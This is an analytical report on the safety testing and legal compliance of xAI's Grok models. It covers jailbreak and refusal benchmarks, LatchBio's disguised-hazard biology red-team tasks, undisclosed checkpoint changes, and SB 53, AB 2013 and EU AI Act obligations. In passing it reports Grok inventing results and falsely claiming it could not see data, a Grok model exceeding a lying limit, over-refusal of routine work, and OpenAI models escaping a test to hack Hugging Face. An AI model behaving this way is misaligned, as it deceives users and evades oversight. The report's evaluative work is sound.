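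An average also understates what a persistent attacker can do. At least one of the 30 attacks worked on Grok for 96 of the 100 requests, and even on GPT-5.2 for 94.

The research non-profit FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) that Grok 4.5 had the weakest safeguards of the four leading models it tested. In the Grok 4.6 card, xAI reports that standard jailbreaks succeeded 0.73 percent of the time against Grok 4.5. The two results are compatible, because a low average can include an attack that works nearly every time.

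xAI wrote in the Grok 4.20 card that it trains the model to refuse clear criminal intent "without over-refusing", and one outside test supports this. *RefusalBench* put prompts about biological research to 19 models in May 2026. Nine of the models refused at least 95 percent of the clearly dangerous prompts. Among those nine, Grok 4.20 refused the fewest harmless prompts, 3 percent, while Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot refused 91 percent. The dangerous set had only 15 prompts, though, and their danger was obvious.

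### LatchBio's disguised biology tasks

LatchBio, a San Francisco company that builds AI tools for biologists, tests the harder case in which the danger is hidden. Its benchmark, BioSecBench-Refusal, gives an AI agent research tasks with data files attached. Of the 107 tasks, 61 are routine analyses adapted from published studies, which a good agent completes. The other 46 are "red-team" tasks, which it refuses. These are invented scenarios that look like ordinary research but conceal a hazard, for instance in a mislabelled file.

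LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, which introduced the benchmark in July 2026, reported that most agents refused routine tasks more often than red-team ones. The likely reason is that the routine tasks were full of words such as "pathogen", which the writers of the red-team tasks had avoided. Many refusals came from filters that blocked the request before the model could process it. GPT-5.5 and Grok each refused six of the 46 red-team tasks, or about 13 percent. LatchBio did not specify which Grok model it tested.

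LatchBio published a new test of Grok 4.6 on 1 September 2026, and xAI announced the results the same day in SpaceXAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026). Grok 4.6 refused 59.2 percent of the red-team tasks and completed 64.8 percent of the routine ones, averaged over three harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions). It was the only model above 50 percent on both measures.

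The benchmark combines the two rates in a harmonic mean, which is twice their product divided by their sum:

2 × 59.2 × 64.8 ÷ (59.2 + 64.8) = 61.9 percent

SpaceXAI reports a "trial-weighted" mean of 62.1 percent. Weighting the two rates by their task counts, 46 and 61, gives 62.3 percent, so weighting and averaging over the harnesses can explain the small difference.

A harmonic mean penalises imbalance. A model that refused everything would get 100 percent on the red-team tasks and 0 on the routine ones, so its ordinary average would be 50 but its harmonic mean would be 0. A model that ignored the tasks and refused at random would score at most 50, by refusing half the time. Grok 4.6's 62 therefore reflects a real but modest ability to tell the two kinds of task apart. No other model passed 50 on both, which shows how hard the problem is.

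The margins of error are wide. With only 46 red-team tasks, the refusal rate could be about 14 points higher or lower on another set of similar tasks, and the rate for routine tasks could differ by about 12 points.

xAI went beyond the evidence in one place. It wrote that Grok 4.6 refuses dangerous queries "more reliably than any other frontier system tested". In LatchBio's July results, the strictest configuration, one of Anthropic's Opus models, refused 62 percent of the red-team tasks, slightly more than Grok did in September. The Opus models were also the most likely to refuse routine work, so Grok's lead is in the balance between the two.

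### What the unrefused 40.8 percent means

Grok 4.6 did not refuse 40.8 percent of the disguised tasks, or about 19 of the 46. In the model card, SpaceXAI reports a "refusal recall" of 100 percent for biology, meaning the model refused every dangerous query in an internal set. A reader of the card alone could conclude that Grok 4.6 never helps with dangerous biology.

The two tests measure different skills. xAI's consists of queries, while LatchBio's requires an agent to open files, work out what a sequence or protein is, and notice that it doesn't fit the stated purpose. Grok sometimes did this well, identifying viral genomes that the testers had cut into fragments and, in one task, declining because a harmless cover story didn't match the attached file. When it failed to refuse, it had presumably either missed the hazard or judged it acceptable. The card's 100 percent figure covers dangers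 the model recognises, and it would be a mistake to extend it to an agent working through a stranger's data.

The 40.8 percent isn't a rate of successful misuse either, because an agent can accept a task and still get it wrong. Neither company reports how many of the accepted red-team tasks Grok completed correctly. The scenarios were also fictional, and a real attacker would need materials and laboratory skill.

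If the routine tasks that Grok did not complete were refusals, it also refused 35 percent of legitimate tasks, about 21 of 61. Most biologists would see far fewer mistaken refusals, because LatchBio chose tasks close to the line between safe and dangerous, and it found no mistaken refusals on its other biology benchmarks.

### One name, several checkpoints

For its September report, LatchBio tested the version of Grok 4.6 then being served and called it "a significant improvement" on the versions it had tested earlier. The report does not give the earlier versions' scores, so the size of the change is unknown.

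Its other publications give some idea of the earlier behaviour. LatchBio's *Grok 4.6 is a Frontier Biology Model* describes 1,716 runs from the day after the release. The model was about as good as the best from Anthropic and OpenAI, and cheaper, but in more than 10 percent of runs it wrongly reported that it could not see data it had been given, and sometimes it then invented a result. In August, *BioSecBench-Function*, by Wang, Xu and colleagues, tested how 22 combinations of model and harness interpreted real data about viruses, bacteria and toxins. Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 together refused 0.68 percent of attempts, compared with 24.6 percent for Anthropic's models and 31.4 percent for OpenAI's. The model may have changed a good deal by September, when it refused more than half of the disguised hazards, but the tasks were different and most of the August ones gave it no reason to refuse.

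xAI could have replaced the weights or changed an instruction that it adds to every conversation. A new filter is a less likely cause, because LatchBio found that nearly all the refusals came from the model itself. That is good news for customers who reach Grok through another company's service, where xAI's filters may be missing. But whatever xAI changed, a company that tested "Grok 4.6" in mid-August and relied on it in September was using something it had not tested.

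SpaceXAI did not update the card to match, although it presents the card's results as those of the final deployed checkpoint. A copy saved on 23 September still lists 17 August as the latest revision, and the changelog for that day does not mention a new checkpoint. In its post of 1 September, xAI compares Grok 4.6 with Grok 4.5 and 4.3 and refers readers to the same card, but does not mention the change within Grok 4.6. The card does not indicate that the model LatchBio praised differs from earlier versions with the same name.

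This time the change seems to have made the model safer. The same practice would also hide a change that made it less safe, and outsiders would notice only if someone happened to repeat a test. xAI could prevent this by giving each checkpoint a dated name, using that name in the API and adding a line to the card whenever it replaces a checkpoint.

LatchBio's results were out of date within three weeks. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.7 on 21 September with a new, larger base model, so neither the 59.2 percent nor the 64.8 percent figure applies to it.

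### Who the testers are

xAI called LatchBio's analysis "independent". There is no public sign that xAI paid for it. The Grok 4.6 card thanks 14 evaluation partners, and LatchBio is not among them. LatchBio announced a partnership with the cloud company Fireworks AI in October 2026, but its posts from October to early December include none with xAI.

LatchBio has a commercial interest in good relations with AI developers. LatchBio's *Latch Biosecurity* page offers them audits and red-teaming, and its job advertisement *Research Partnerships Lead* mentions work with "many frontier labs" without naming them. xAI could be one of these customers. Neither company stated in its September post whether xAI had paid LatchBio. However, LatchBio had published a frank list of Grok 4.6's faults the day after the model's release, which a company eager to please xAI would probably not have done.

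Government testers have no such interest, but the cards from Grok 4 to Grok 4.6 include none of their results. According to Stein-Perlman, xAI removed a mention of the UK AI Security Institute from the Grok 4 card. None of the 14 partners listed in the Grok 4.6 card is a government body.

The table sets each outside result beside the closest figure from xAI.

| Outside test | Date | Version | Outside result | Closest result from xAI |
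|---|---|---|---|---|
| *xAI’s Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* | 10–11 July 2025 | Grok 4 at launch | Answered dangerous requests; no rate | 0–1% of harmful requests answered, in August |
| Microsoft | Page updated September 2025 | Grok 4 | Less aligned than other models on offer | As above |
| Ma and colleagues | January 2026 | Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.6% safe on standard tests; 46.4% under jailbreaks | Grok 4.1: 5–7% answered; 0–2% with jailbreaks |
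| *RefusalBench* | May 2026 | Grok 4.20 | 3% of harmless biology prompts refused | None |
| *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* | July 2026 | Grok 4.5 | Weakest safeguards of four models | 0.73% of standard jailbreaks succeed |
| Wang and colleagues | August 2026 | Grok 4.5 and 4.6 | 0.68% of biology attempts refused | None |
| LatchBio | 1 September 2026 | Grok 4.6 as then served | 59.2% of disguised hazards refused; 64.8% of routine tasks completed | 100% of dangerous biology queries refused |

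### Image generation

All of these tests concern what Grok writes or does as an agent. The January 2026 scandal, which led California's attorney general to investigate, was about sexualised images of women and children that Grok had produced. By then xAI had published cards for Grok 4, Grok Code Fast 1, Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1. None of their safety results covers image generation. xAI's refusal test included requests about child sexual exploitation, but it graded the language model's replies, and Grok makes images with a separate tool.

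In the later cards, xAI reports that Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 complied with 0.00 percent of child safety requests. This result is easy to misread, because it doesn't show whether Grok's image tool would undress a person in a photograph. SpaceXAI describes Grok 4.6 as a model that accepts text and images but produces only text, and mentions images for Grok 4.5 only as something the model can interpret.

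In the month of the scandal, Ma and colleagues published safety results for two other image generators, Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. On their standard test, 60 percent of Nano Banana Pro's results were safe, compared with 48 percent of Seedream's. Under attack, Seedream's share fell to about 20 percent. They did not test Grok's image tool, so their study can't show whether it was worse than its competitors.

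SpaceX later warned investors about Grok's "spicy" mode, listing it among the risks in the papers for its initial public offering, according to PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's spicy mode as a risk*. The warning alerts shareholders to possible losses, but parents and people whose photographs are on X would need to know how often the image tool refuses to sexualise a real person, which the cards don't report.

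## Whether xAI's documents meet California law

When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, no American law required a safety report for it. California's SB 53 introduced that requirement for the most powerful models. The governor approved the bill on 29 September 2025 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. xAI published the model cards for Grok 4.20, 4.5 and 4.6 after that date. No court or state agency has publicly ruled on whether any of them complies, so the main guide is the wording of the statute.

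### Who the law covers

The California statute reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model or begun to. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers have more duties, and only they can be fined.

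xAI almost certainly exceeds the revenue limit. Affiliates include any company under common control, and IAPP (2026), a privacy professionals' association, notes that xAI owns X. SpaceX has been an affiliate since it bought xAI in February 2026. Park puts the rent that Google and Anthropic pay the company for computing at about $2.2 billion a month.

It is less certain whether xAI's models meet the computing threshold, because the company's model cards don't give the amount of computing used in training. Brookings wrote that the threshold was "several orders of magnitude" above current training runs and that no current model met it. But a chart in *Landmark laws for AI transparency* lists Grok 3 and Grok 4 beside the threshold.

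A rough calculation suggests that Brookings is wrong about the size of the gap. Training takes about six operations for each active parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. SpaceXAI describes Grok 4.5 and 4.6 as a "1.5T-scale" family, which presumably means 1.5 trillion parameters. If xAI trained them on 20 trillion tokens, a plausible guess, the total depends on how many parameters are active at once:

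- All of them: 6 × 1.5 trillion × 20 trillion = 1.8 × 10²⁶, above the limit.
- A tenth of them: 1.8 × 10²⁵, below the limit by a factor of less than six.

Park describes Grok 4.5 as a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the first figure is too high for that amount of text. Neither figure includes reinforcement learning, which can add a lot. The best evidence that SB 53 covers at least one xAI model is the December 2025 version of the FAIF, in which xAI states that the framework complies with the law. xAI probably wouldn't write this if the law covered none of its models. But the duty to publish a report applies to each frontier model separately, so xAI could still argue that a particular Grok model falls below the limit.

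### What a large developer must publish

A large frontier developer must publish a framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten subjects:

- outside standards and industry best practice
- thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk
- safeguards based on the results of its assessments
- review of those results before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company
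- the use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- updates, including how the company decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report
- security of unreleased model weights
- response to serious incidents
- internal governance
- risks from internal use, such as a model getting around oversight

The list of required disclosures is long, but the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee observed in its analysis that the bill prescribes no particular standards for them. A company must explain how it handles catastrophic risk, but it can choose weak standards.

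The June 2026 version of the FAIF has no numerical limit and states no risk tier. xAI can argue that the law requires it only to describe its approach to thresholds, not to publish them. The opposing argument is that the statute requires xAI to describe how it defines its thresholds, and the phrase "a threshold has been reached" does not do that. The second reading better fits the law's stated aim of objective reporting, but no authority has decided which is correct. Removing both old limits also looks like a material modification, for which the law requires xAI to publish a justification within 30 days.

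Frontier developers must also publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include seven basic facts, and large developers must add four summaries about catastrophic risk. A model card can serve as the report if it contains all the required information.

The law permits redactions to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. In the December FAIF, xAI reserves the right to redact information to protect its "intellectual property", a broader category than trade secrets.

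A large developer that fails to publish a compliant document, makes a prohibited false statement or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it. *Landmark laws for AI transparency* mentions fines of up to $10 million for repeated violations, but that figure isn't in the enacted text. If Park's figures are right, the maximum for one violation equals about 20 minutes of the rent xAI receives from Google and Anthropic. The statute doesn't specify whether a report with four missing items is one violation or four.

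### The three cards against the statute's list

The table checks the cards for Grok 4.20, Grok 4.5 (14 July version) and Grok 4.6 (17 August revision) against the eleven items. "Arguably met" means the card contains something relevant, but a strict reader could say it doesn't meet the item.

| Item in SB 53 | Grok 4.20 | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's website | Met | Arguably met: links to pages on x.ai | Arguably met: links to pages on x.ai |
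| A way for people to contact the developer | Met: a press email address | Not found | Not found |
| Release date | Not found | Not found | Arguably met: cover date is the release date |
| Supported languages | Arguably met: five named, "several dozen others" | Not found | Not found |
| Output modalities | Met: text, with images through a tool | Arguably met: "primarily" text | Met: text |
| Intended uses | Met | Met | Met |
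| Restrictions on use | Met | Met | Met |
| Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments | Met: refers to the FAIF | Arguably met: has tests, no mention of the FAIF | Met: refers to the FAIF |
| Results of those assessments | Arguably met: no figure for one of the FAIF's two limits | Arguably met: scores, but no threshold | Arguably met: scores, but no threshold |
| Extent of third-party evaluators' involvement | Met | Not found for catastrophic risk | Met |
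| Other steps taken under the framework | Arguably met: describes safeguards | Arguably met: describes safeguards | Arguably met: describes safeguards |

The Grok 4.20 card does best, with seven items met and only one not found. xAI appears to have written it with the statute in mind, since it has paragraphs headed "Supported languages", "Supported output modalities" and "Intended uses and restrictions". The missing item is the release date. The card is dated 7 April and describes the model as already available "as of writing", but doesn't give the date it first became available to the public.

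The Grok 4.5 card is the weakest. It lacks four items, three of which would take one line each. One of those three is the list of languages the product supports. SpaceXAI names the six languages used in its refusal test, but testing in Arabic doesn't show that the product supports Arabic. The fourth omission is more serious. The outside companies named in the card tested coding and office work, and SpaceXAI doesn't say whether anyone outside xAI assessed catastrophic risk. If nobody did, the company arguably still has to disclose that, because the statute covers the extent of outside assessment, which can be zero.

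In the Grok 4.6 card, SpaceXAI restores some of this by mentioning the outside tests of hacking and weapons refusals. The law requires a summary of the evaluators' involvement but not their names, so xAI's practice of not naming most safety testers is probably lawful.

The results row is the hardest to judge because a summary can omit detail. The Grok 4.20 card omits the answer rate on restricted biology and chemistry queries, even though one of the FAIF's two limits at the time was on that rate. The later cards give many scores but no threshold to compare them with.

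xAI has a general defence to the gaps, which is that the information may be elsewhere on its website. Its launch announcements are dated, for example, and its site could list supported languages. The statute doesn't require a model card at all. But it does call for "a transparency report containing all of the following", which suggests one document that a reader can find, rather than facts scattered over several pages.

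### Late cards, betas and changed checkpoints

SB 53 requires the report "before, or concurrently with" deployment. xAI released Grok 4.5 to programmers and API customers on 8 July and published its model card on 14 July. The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, and a paying API customer is a third party. This counts against an argument xAI could make, that 8 July was only the first stage of a release that had yet to reach its consumer apps.

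xAI could also argue that the launch page and the card together make up the report. That might work for the release date, which the public knew on the first day. It doesn't work for the risk assessments, which the public could not read until the card appeared. Six days is not concurrent in any ordinary sense, so if Grok 4.5 is a frontier model, its report was late. Nor does it help that xAI later changed the date on its announcement to 16 July, since the duty depends on when customers got access.

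Grok 4.20's model card came 49 days after the model's reported public launch in beta. Whether that met the law depends on whether a beta counts as deployment. The statute doesn't mention betas, and it exempts only access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model. A company could argue that this describes a beta exactly, because the purpose of a beta is to find faults in an unfinished version, and that a full report on a model still in training would soon be out of date.

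The exemption better fits a smaller group, such as the outside evaluators who received an early version of Grok 4.20. Most people use a chatbot to get answers, not to evaluate it. If the label "beta" were enough, a developer could put off its report indefinitely by keeping the label. The stronger reading is therefore that a beta open to the general public is a deployment. A test with a few hundred selected users would be a closer case.

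The version of Grok 4.6 that LatchBio tested in September behaved differently from earlier versions with the same name. SB 53 requires a new report if that version was "substantially modified". The law doesn't define the phrase, but it requires each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides what counts.

The argument for a new report is that the change affected how often the model refused requests involving disguised biological hazards, which is close to the law's central concern. But developers constantly adjust safeguards, and having to report every adjustment might discourage improvements. It is also harder to call the result a modified model if xAI changed only the instructions. The case for a new report would be much stronger if the change had made Grok less safe or more capable. No authority has ruled on any of these timing questions.

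If Grok 4.3 is a frontier model and xAI never published a model card or other report for it, that would be a clearer violation than a late report, because xAI could not argue about timing.

### False statements and broken promises

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and its management. It also bans such statements by large developers about how they follow their own frameworks. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. That exemption probably protects honest mistakes such as the wrong scores that xAI corrected in the Grok 4.6 card.

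The card's claim that Grok 4.6 scores below the FAIF's thresholds on dual-use knowledge is the one most open to challenge under this rule, because the version of the FAIF it cites contains no such thresholds. A prosecutor could call the claim misleading, because a customer would assume that xAI had measured the model against a public standard. If xAI has internal thresholds and the model is below them, the claim is badly worded but true in substance. The attorney general could find out by demanding the internal thresholds and checking when xAI wrote them.

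The law also makes a company's own framework binding. When xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 in August 2025, the model exceeded the company's limit on lying, but xAI risked only criticism. Rocket Drew reported the breach for The Information the week Newsom signed the bill and named xAI as a company that should heed the new law (Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*). The same release today could cost xAI up to $1 million if the law covered the model and the limit were still in force.

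A company also has a reason to promise less when its promises are binding. xAI removed its two numerical limits six months after the law took effect, though there is no evidence that legal risk was the reason.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

There is no public sign that California has taken action against xAI under SB 53, that anyone has filed a formal complaint, or that an official body has published a review of xAI's compliance. The attorney general's investigation of Grok's sexualised images concerns a different kind of harm from the catastrophic risks that SB 53 covers.

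The silence is weak evidence that xAI complies. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Outsiders can count the items missing from a model card, as above, but they can't check how much computing went into a model or the summaries of internal risk that large developers send to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Those summaries are exempt from public records requests.

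*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, treats basic questions about the law as still open a year after it passed, including which companies it should cover and how detailed a framework must be. The state's first annual reports on safety incidents and whistleblowers are due from January 2027, but they will be anonymised, so they are unlikely to show whether xAI was involved. By the same date, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer.

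SB 53's incident rules are narrow, since most categories of reportable incident require death, injury or catastrophic damage. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not apply. If a Grok model did something similar, xAI might have no duty to report it either. OpenAI, which had opposed the bill, later asked the state to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

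### AB 2013 and the data behind Grok

AB 2013 applies much more widely than SB 53 because it has no computing or revenue threshold. It covers generative AI released since January 2022 that the public in California can use, including every public version of Grok. The law firm Mintz (2026) describes narrow exemptions for security tools, aircraft operation and national defence. Developers must post their documentation before each release or substantial modification, according to the legislative digest on CalMatters.

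The documentation has to include a high-level summary of the training datasets that addresses twelve topics:

- **Origin:** the sources or owners of the data, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and whether it includes material under copyright, trademark or patent
- **People:** whether it includes personal information or aggregate consumer information
- **Content:** the number of data points (a range is enough), their types, how the data serves the system's purpose, and any cleaning or processing
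- **Dates:** when the developer collected the data, including whether collection continues, and when it first used the data
- **Synthetic data:** whether the developer used data generated by AI

Anthropic and OpenAI have posted summaries under the law, as Hattingh notes in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI. No equivalent summary from xAI has turned up, though one may exist. The model cards can't take its place. In the Grok 4.6 card, SpaceXAI mentions public data, internally generated data, data to which it has "secured the necessary rights" and anonymised records of programmers' work in Cursor. It also gives a cutoff of January 2026 for the main training data. The card thus gives some information about origin, dates and synthetic data, but none about the number of data points, copyright or whether the public data contains personal information.

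xAI has also published a *Public Summary of Training Content* for Grok 4.5, a title taken from the European Union's template. California doesn't prescribe a form, so a document written for Europe could satisfy AB 2013 if it covered all twelve topics and xAI posted it on time. It would not cover earlier models.

### xAI's suit against AB 2013

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. It asked a federal court to declare the law unconstitutional and to bar the state permanently from enforcing it, according to Goodwin (2026), a law firm. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the complaint's description of the law as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime".

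*xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) summarises the company's two main claims. xAI argues that the law violates the Fifth Amendment by forcing it to give up trade secrets, and the First Amendment by compelling it to speak. IAPP also lists a Fourteenth Amendment claim.

The trade-secret claim depends largely on how much detail a "high-level summary" requires. xAI says its datasets are valuable because competitors don't know what is in them, which is plausible for a list of particular sources or a method for combining them. But the more general the required summary, the less a competitor could learn from it. To show serious harm, xAI has to argue that the law demands detail, and the state can respond that the summary need only be "high-level". A Tech Policy Press commentary makes the state's case, noting that the law doesn't require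 source code or model weights and requires only a general description of the data.

SB 53 lets a company redact trade secrets, but AB 2013 has no such clause. This may explain why xAI says it complies with SB 53 and is suing over AB 2013.

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013 while the case continues, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win (PPC Land, 2026). The ruling was preliminary and did not decide whether the law is constitutional. Developers must comply in the meantime, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026).

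xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Supporters of the law filed briefs in July, among them one from Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology and 28 scholars and groups, which the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026) describes. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) expected an opinion before the end of the year. None is known as of early December, nor is any action by the state to enforce AB 2013 against xAI.

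The appeal could affect SB 53 too. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling could nullify other disclosure laws. If forcing a company to describe its training data violates the First Amendment, xAI or another developer could make a similar argument about describing its risk assessments. The state could reply that preventing mass deaths is a weightier reason for compelled disclosure than informing consumers about data. A narrow ruling based on trade secrets would threaten SB 53 much less, because that law allows redactions.

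### Federal action

The federal government could also override both laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, though, and Congress had passed no law displacing SB 53 or AB 2013 by early December 2026. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the US government has said it wants a federal framework to replace the states' varying rules. SB 53 includes a provision that it doesn't apply where federal law preempts it. Until Congress preempts the two laws or a court blocks them, xAI must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and a training-data summary with every public release of Grok.

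## Whether xAI's documents meet European Union law

The European Union's AI Act requires more information from developers than California's SB 53 does, but most of it goes to regulators or business customers. The only document that every developer must make public is a summary of the training data. The Act doesn't require a public model card, so xAI could publish every Grok card late without breaching it. Even flawless cards wouldn't show that xAI complies, because it could still be in breach over a filing that outsiders haven't seen.

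### Who sees which document

The Act calls a company that develops a general-purpose AI model and puts it on the EU market a "provider". The European Commission's *Article 53* page, which gives the text as amended up to July 2026, lists four main duties for every provider:

- keep technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
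- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template

EU law requires the technical documentation to include the computing power used in training. xAI's model cards omit that figure, and whether SB 53 covers Grok depends on it. The AI Office can request the figure from xAI.

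The Act also sets a minimum for the information xAI must give other companies. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the list in *Annex 12*, and it starts with the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy and release date. A model card can supply much of this, but so can a private document sent to customers. The Act requires xAI to have a copyright policy but not to publish it.

The AI Act places further duties on providers of models "with systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, a model is presumed to belong in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Grok 4.5 and 4.6 are very probably above it. The lower of the two training estimates used to assess them against California's threshold is 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That estimate assumed 20 trillion tokens of text, but xAI's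 training summary gives only a minimum of 10 trillion. Training on exactly 10 trillion would take 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU threshold, before counting images, video and reinforcement learning.

The provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk must notify the Commission. Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, it must also evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, and reduce the risks it finds. It must report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect the model and its physical infrastructure. Article 55 doesn't require it to publish any of this.

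### One chapter out of three

The Act states these duties in general terms, so independent experts wrote a code of practice that turns them into specific steps. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. It is voluntary, but signing and following it is a recognised way for a company to show that it complies with the Act.

xAI announced on 31 July 2025, two days before the duties began, that it would sign only the safety chapter (Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025)). It said that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright provisions overreach. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* confirms the partial signature. It lists 21 signatories, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and then adds in a separate sentence that xAI signed the Safety and Security chapter.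 For transparency and copyright, xAI has to show compliance through "alternative adequate means".

The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes the two main documents that the safety chapter requires. The first is a framework for managing systemic risks across all the company's models. The second is a Model Report for each model, which explains how the company assessed the risks, what it did about them and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The company must send both to the AI Office. It must also publish summarised versions, but only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, which gives it wide discretion over what to publish. xAI could reasonably offer its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework and its model cards as the public summaries.

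A Model Report should contain several things missing from the cards. It has to give the reasons for releasing the model, which the Grok 4 card does not, and include any available reports from independent outside evaluators. If xAI has filed a proper report on Grok 4.6, the AI Office may well know who tested the model for hacking and what they found. Readers of the card know only that unnamed third parties "corroborated" xAI's results.

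xAI's framework has moved closer to the code. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) set the August 2025 framework beside the code's measures, one of which makes release depend on whether the company judges the systemic risks acceptable. xAI had promised only to balance various factors. Its June 2026 version adopts the code's approach, and it adds harmful manipulation, which is one of the four risks that the code tells every signatory to assess.

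Two gaps remain in the published text. The code requires measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached, but xAI mentions tiers without defining any. The code also requires the company to assign responsibility for systemic risk at every level of the organisation, but the framework doesn't name who decides on a release. Neither gap proves a breach, because the AI Office may hold a longer version. If the published framework is the full version, xAI is not meeting its commitment under the code to define risk tiers.

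xAI's refusal to sign the transparency chapter costs the public less than it seems to. That chapter consists mainly of a form with technical details for the AI Office and for companies building on the model, and a signatory doesn't have to publish it. Nor did xAI escape all documentation by refusing. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, the extra documentation for models with systemic risk falls under the safety chapter, which xAI did sign.

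### Grok 4 has until 2027

The duties began on 2 August 2025 for new models. The Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Grok 4 came out on 9 July 2025, about three weeks before the first of those dates. Assuming that Europeans had access from the launch, xAI has another eight months, until August 2027, to produce its documents, and it may no longer offer the model by then. xAI did not breach the AI Act by failing to publish a safety report in July 2025, and it is not breaching the Act today by having no training summary for Grok 4.

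It is harder to tell when the duties start to apply to the models in between: Grok 4 Fast, 4.1, 4.20 and 4.3. All came out after August 2025, and xAI published no training summary for any of them. Whether that is a breach depends on whether they count as new models. The Commission's guidelines treat everything a provider does after the large initial training run, including fine-tuning, as part of the same model's lifecycle. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, says in strong terms that later development by the original provider is "never a new model".

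If Grok 4.1 was developed from Grok 4's training run, xAI could argue that the two are legally the same model and have the same 2027 deadline. xAI could not make that argument for a model built on a new training run. It doesn't say in its cards which of the four models had their own run, so outsiders can't settle the question. The guidelines are also not binding, and a court might be reluctant to let a company extend a transition period by improving an old model indefinitely.

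Grok 4.6 is a much simpler case. SpaceXAI describes it as a fine-tuned version of Grok 4.5, which went on the EU market on 14 July 2026, and says Grok 4.6 was released in Europe on 12 August, ten days after enforcement started. Both dates are well after the duties began.

| Duty | Who sees the result | Grok 4 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | AI Office, on request | Due by 2 August 2027 | Already due; not public |
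| Information for companies building on the model | Those companies | Due by 2 August 2027 | Already due; the card covers part of it |
| Copyright policy | No duty to publish | Due by 2 August 2027 | Already due; no published policy found |
| Training-content summary | Everyone | Due by 2 August 2027; none found | Published 12 August 2026, with gaps |
| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Mainly the AI Office | Due by 2 August 2027, if it poses systemic risk | Already due, if it poses systemic risk; filings not public |

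The same lifecycle rule applies to the version of Grok 4.6 that LatchBio found much changed in September. In California, xAI needs a new report only if the change was big enough. EU law probably treats the changed version as the same model, but xAI has to revise its existing documents. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* quotes the requirement that a provider keep them up to date throughout the model's "entire lifecycle". The AI Office may have received an update on the September version even though xAI didn't change the public card.

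Grok 4.7 has a new and larger base model, so it appears to count as a new model under the guidelines and would need its own training summary once it is on the EU market. No such summary has been found.

### The training-content summary

For most of the first year, xAI published no training summary. In March 2026, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate*, published in Tech Policy Press, found none from xAI, OpenAI or Google. xAI's first summary covers Grok 4.5 and is dated 8 July 2026, 25 days before the Commission could start fining companies. xAI added a summary for a voice model on 29 July, and on 12 August it updated the Grok 4.5 summary to cover Grok 4.6.

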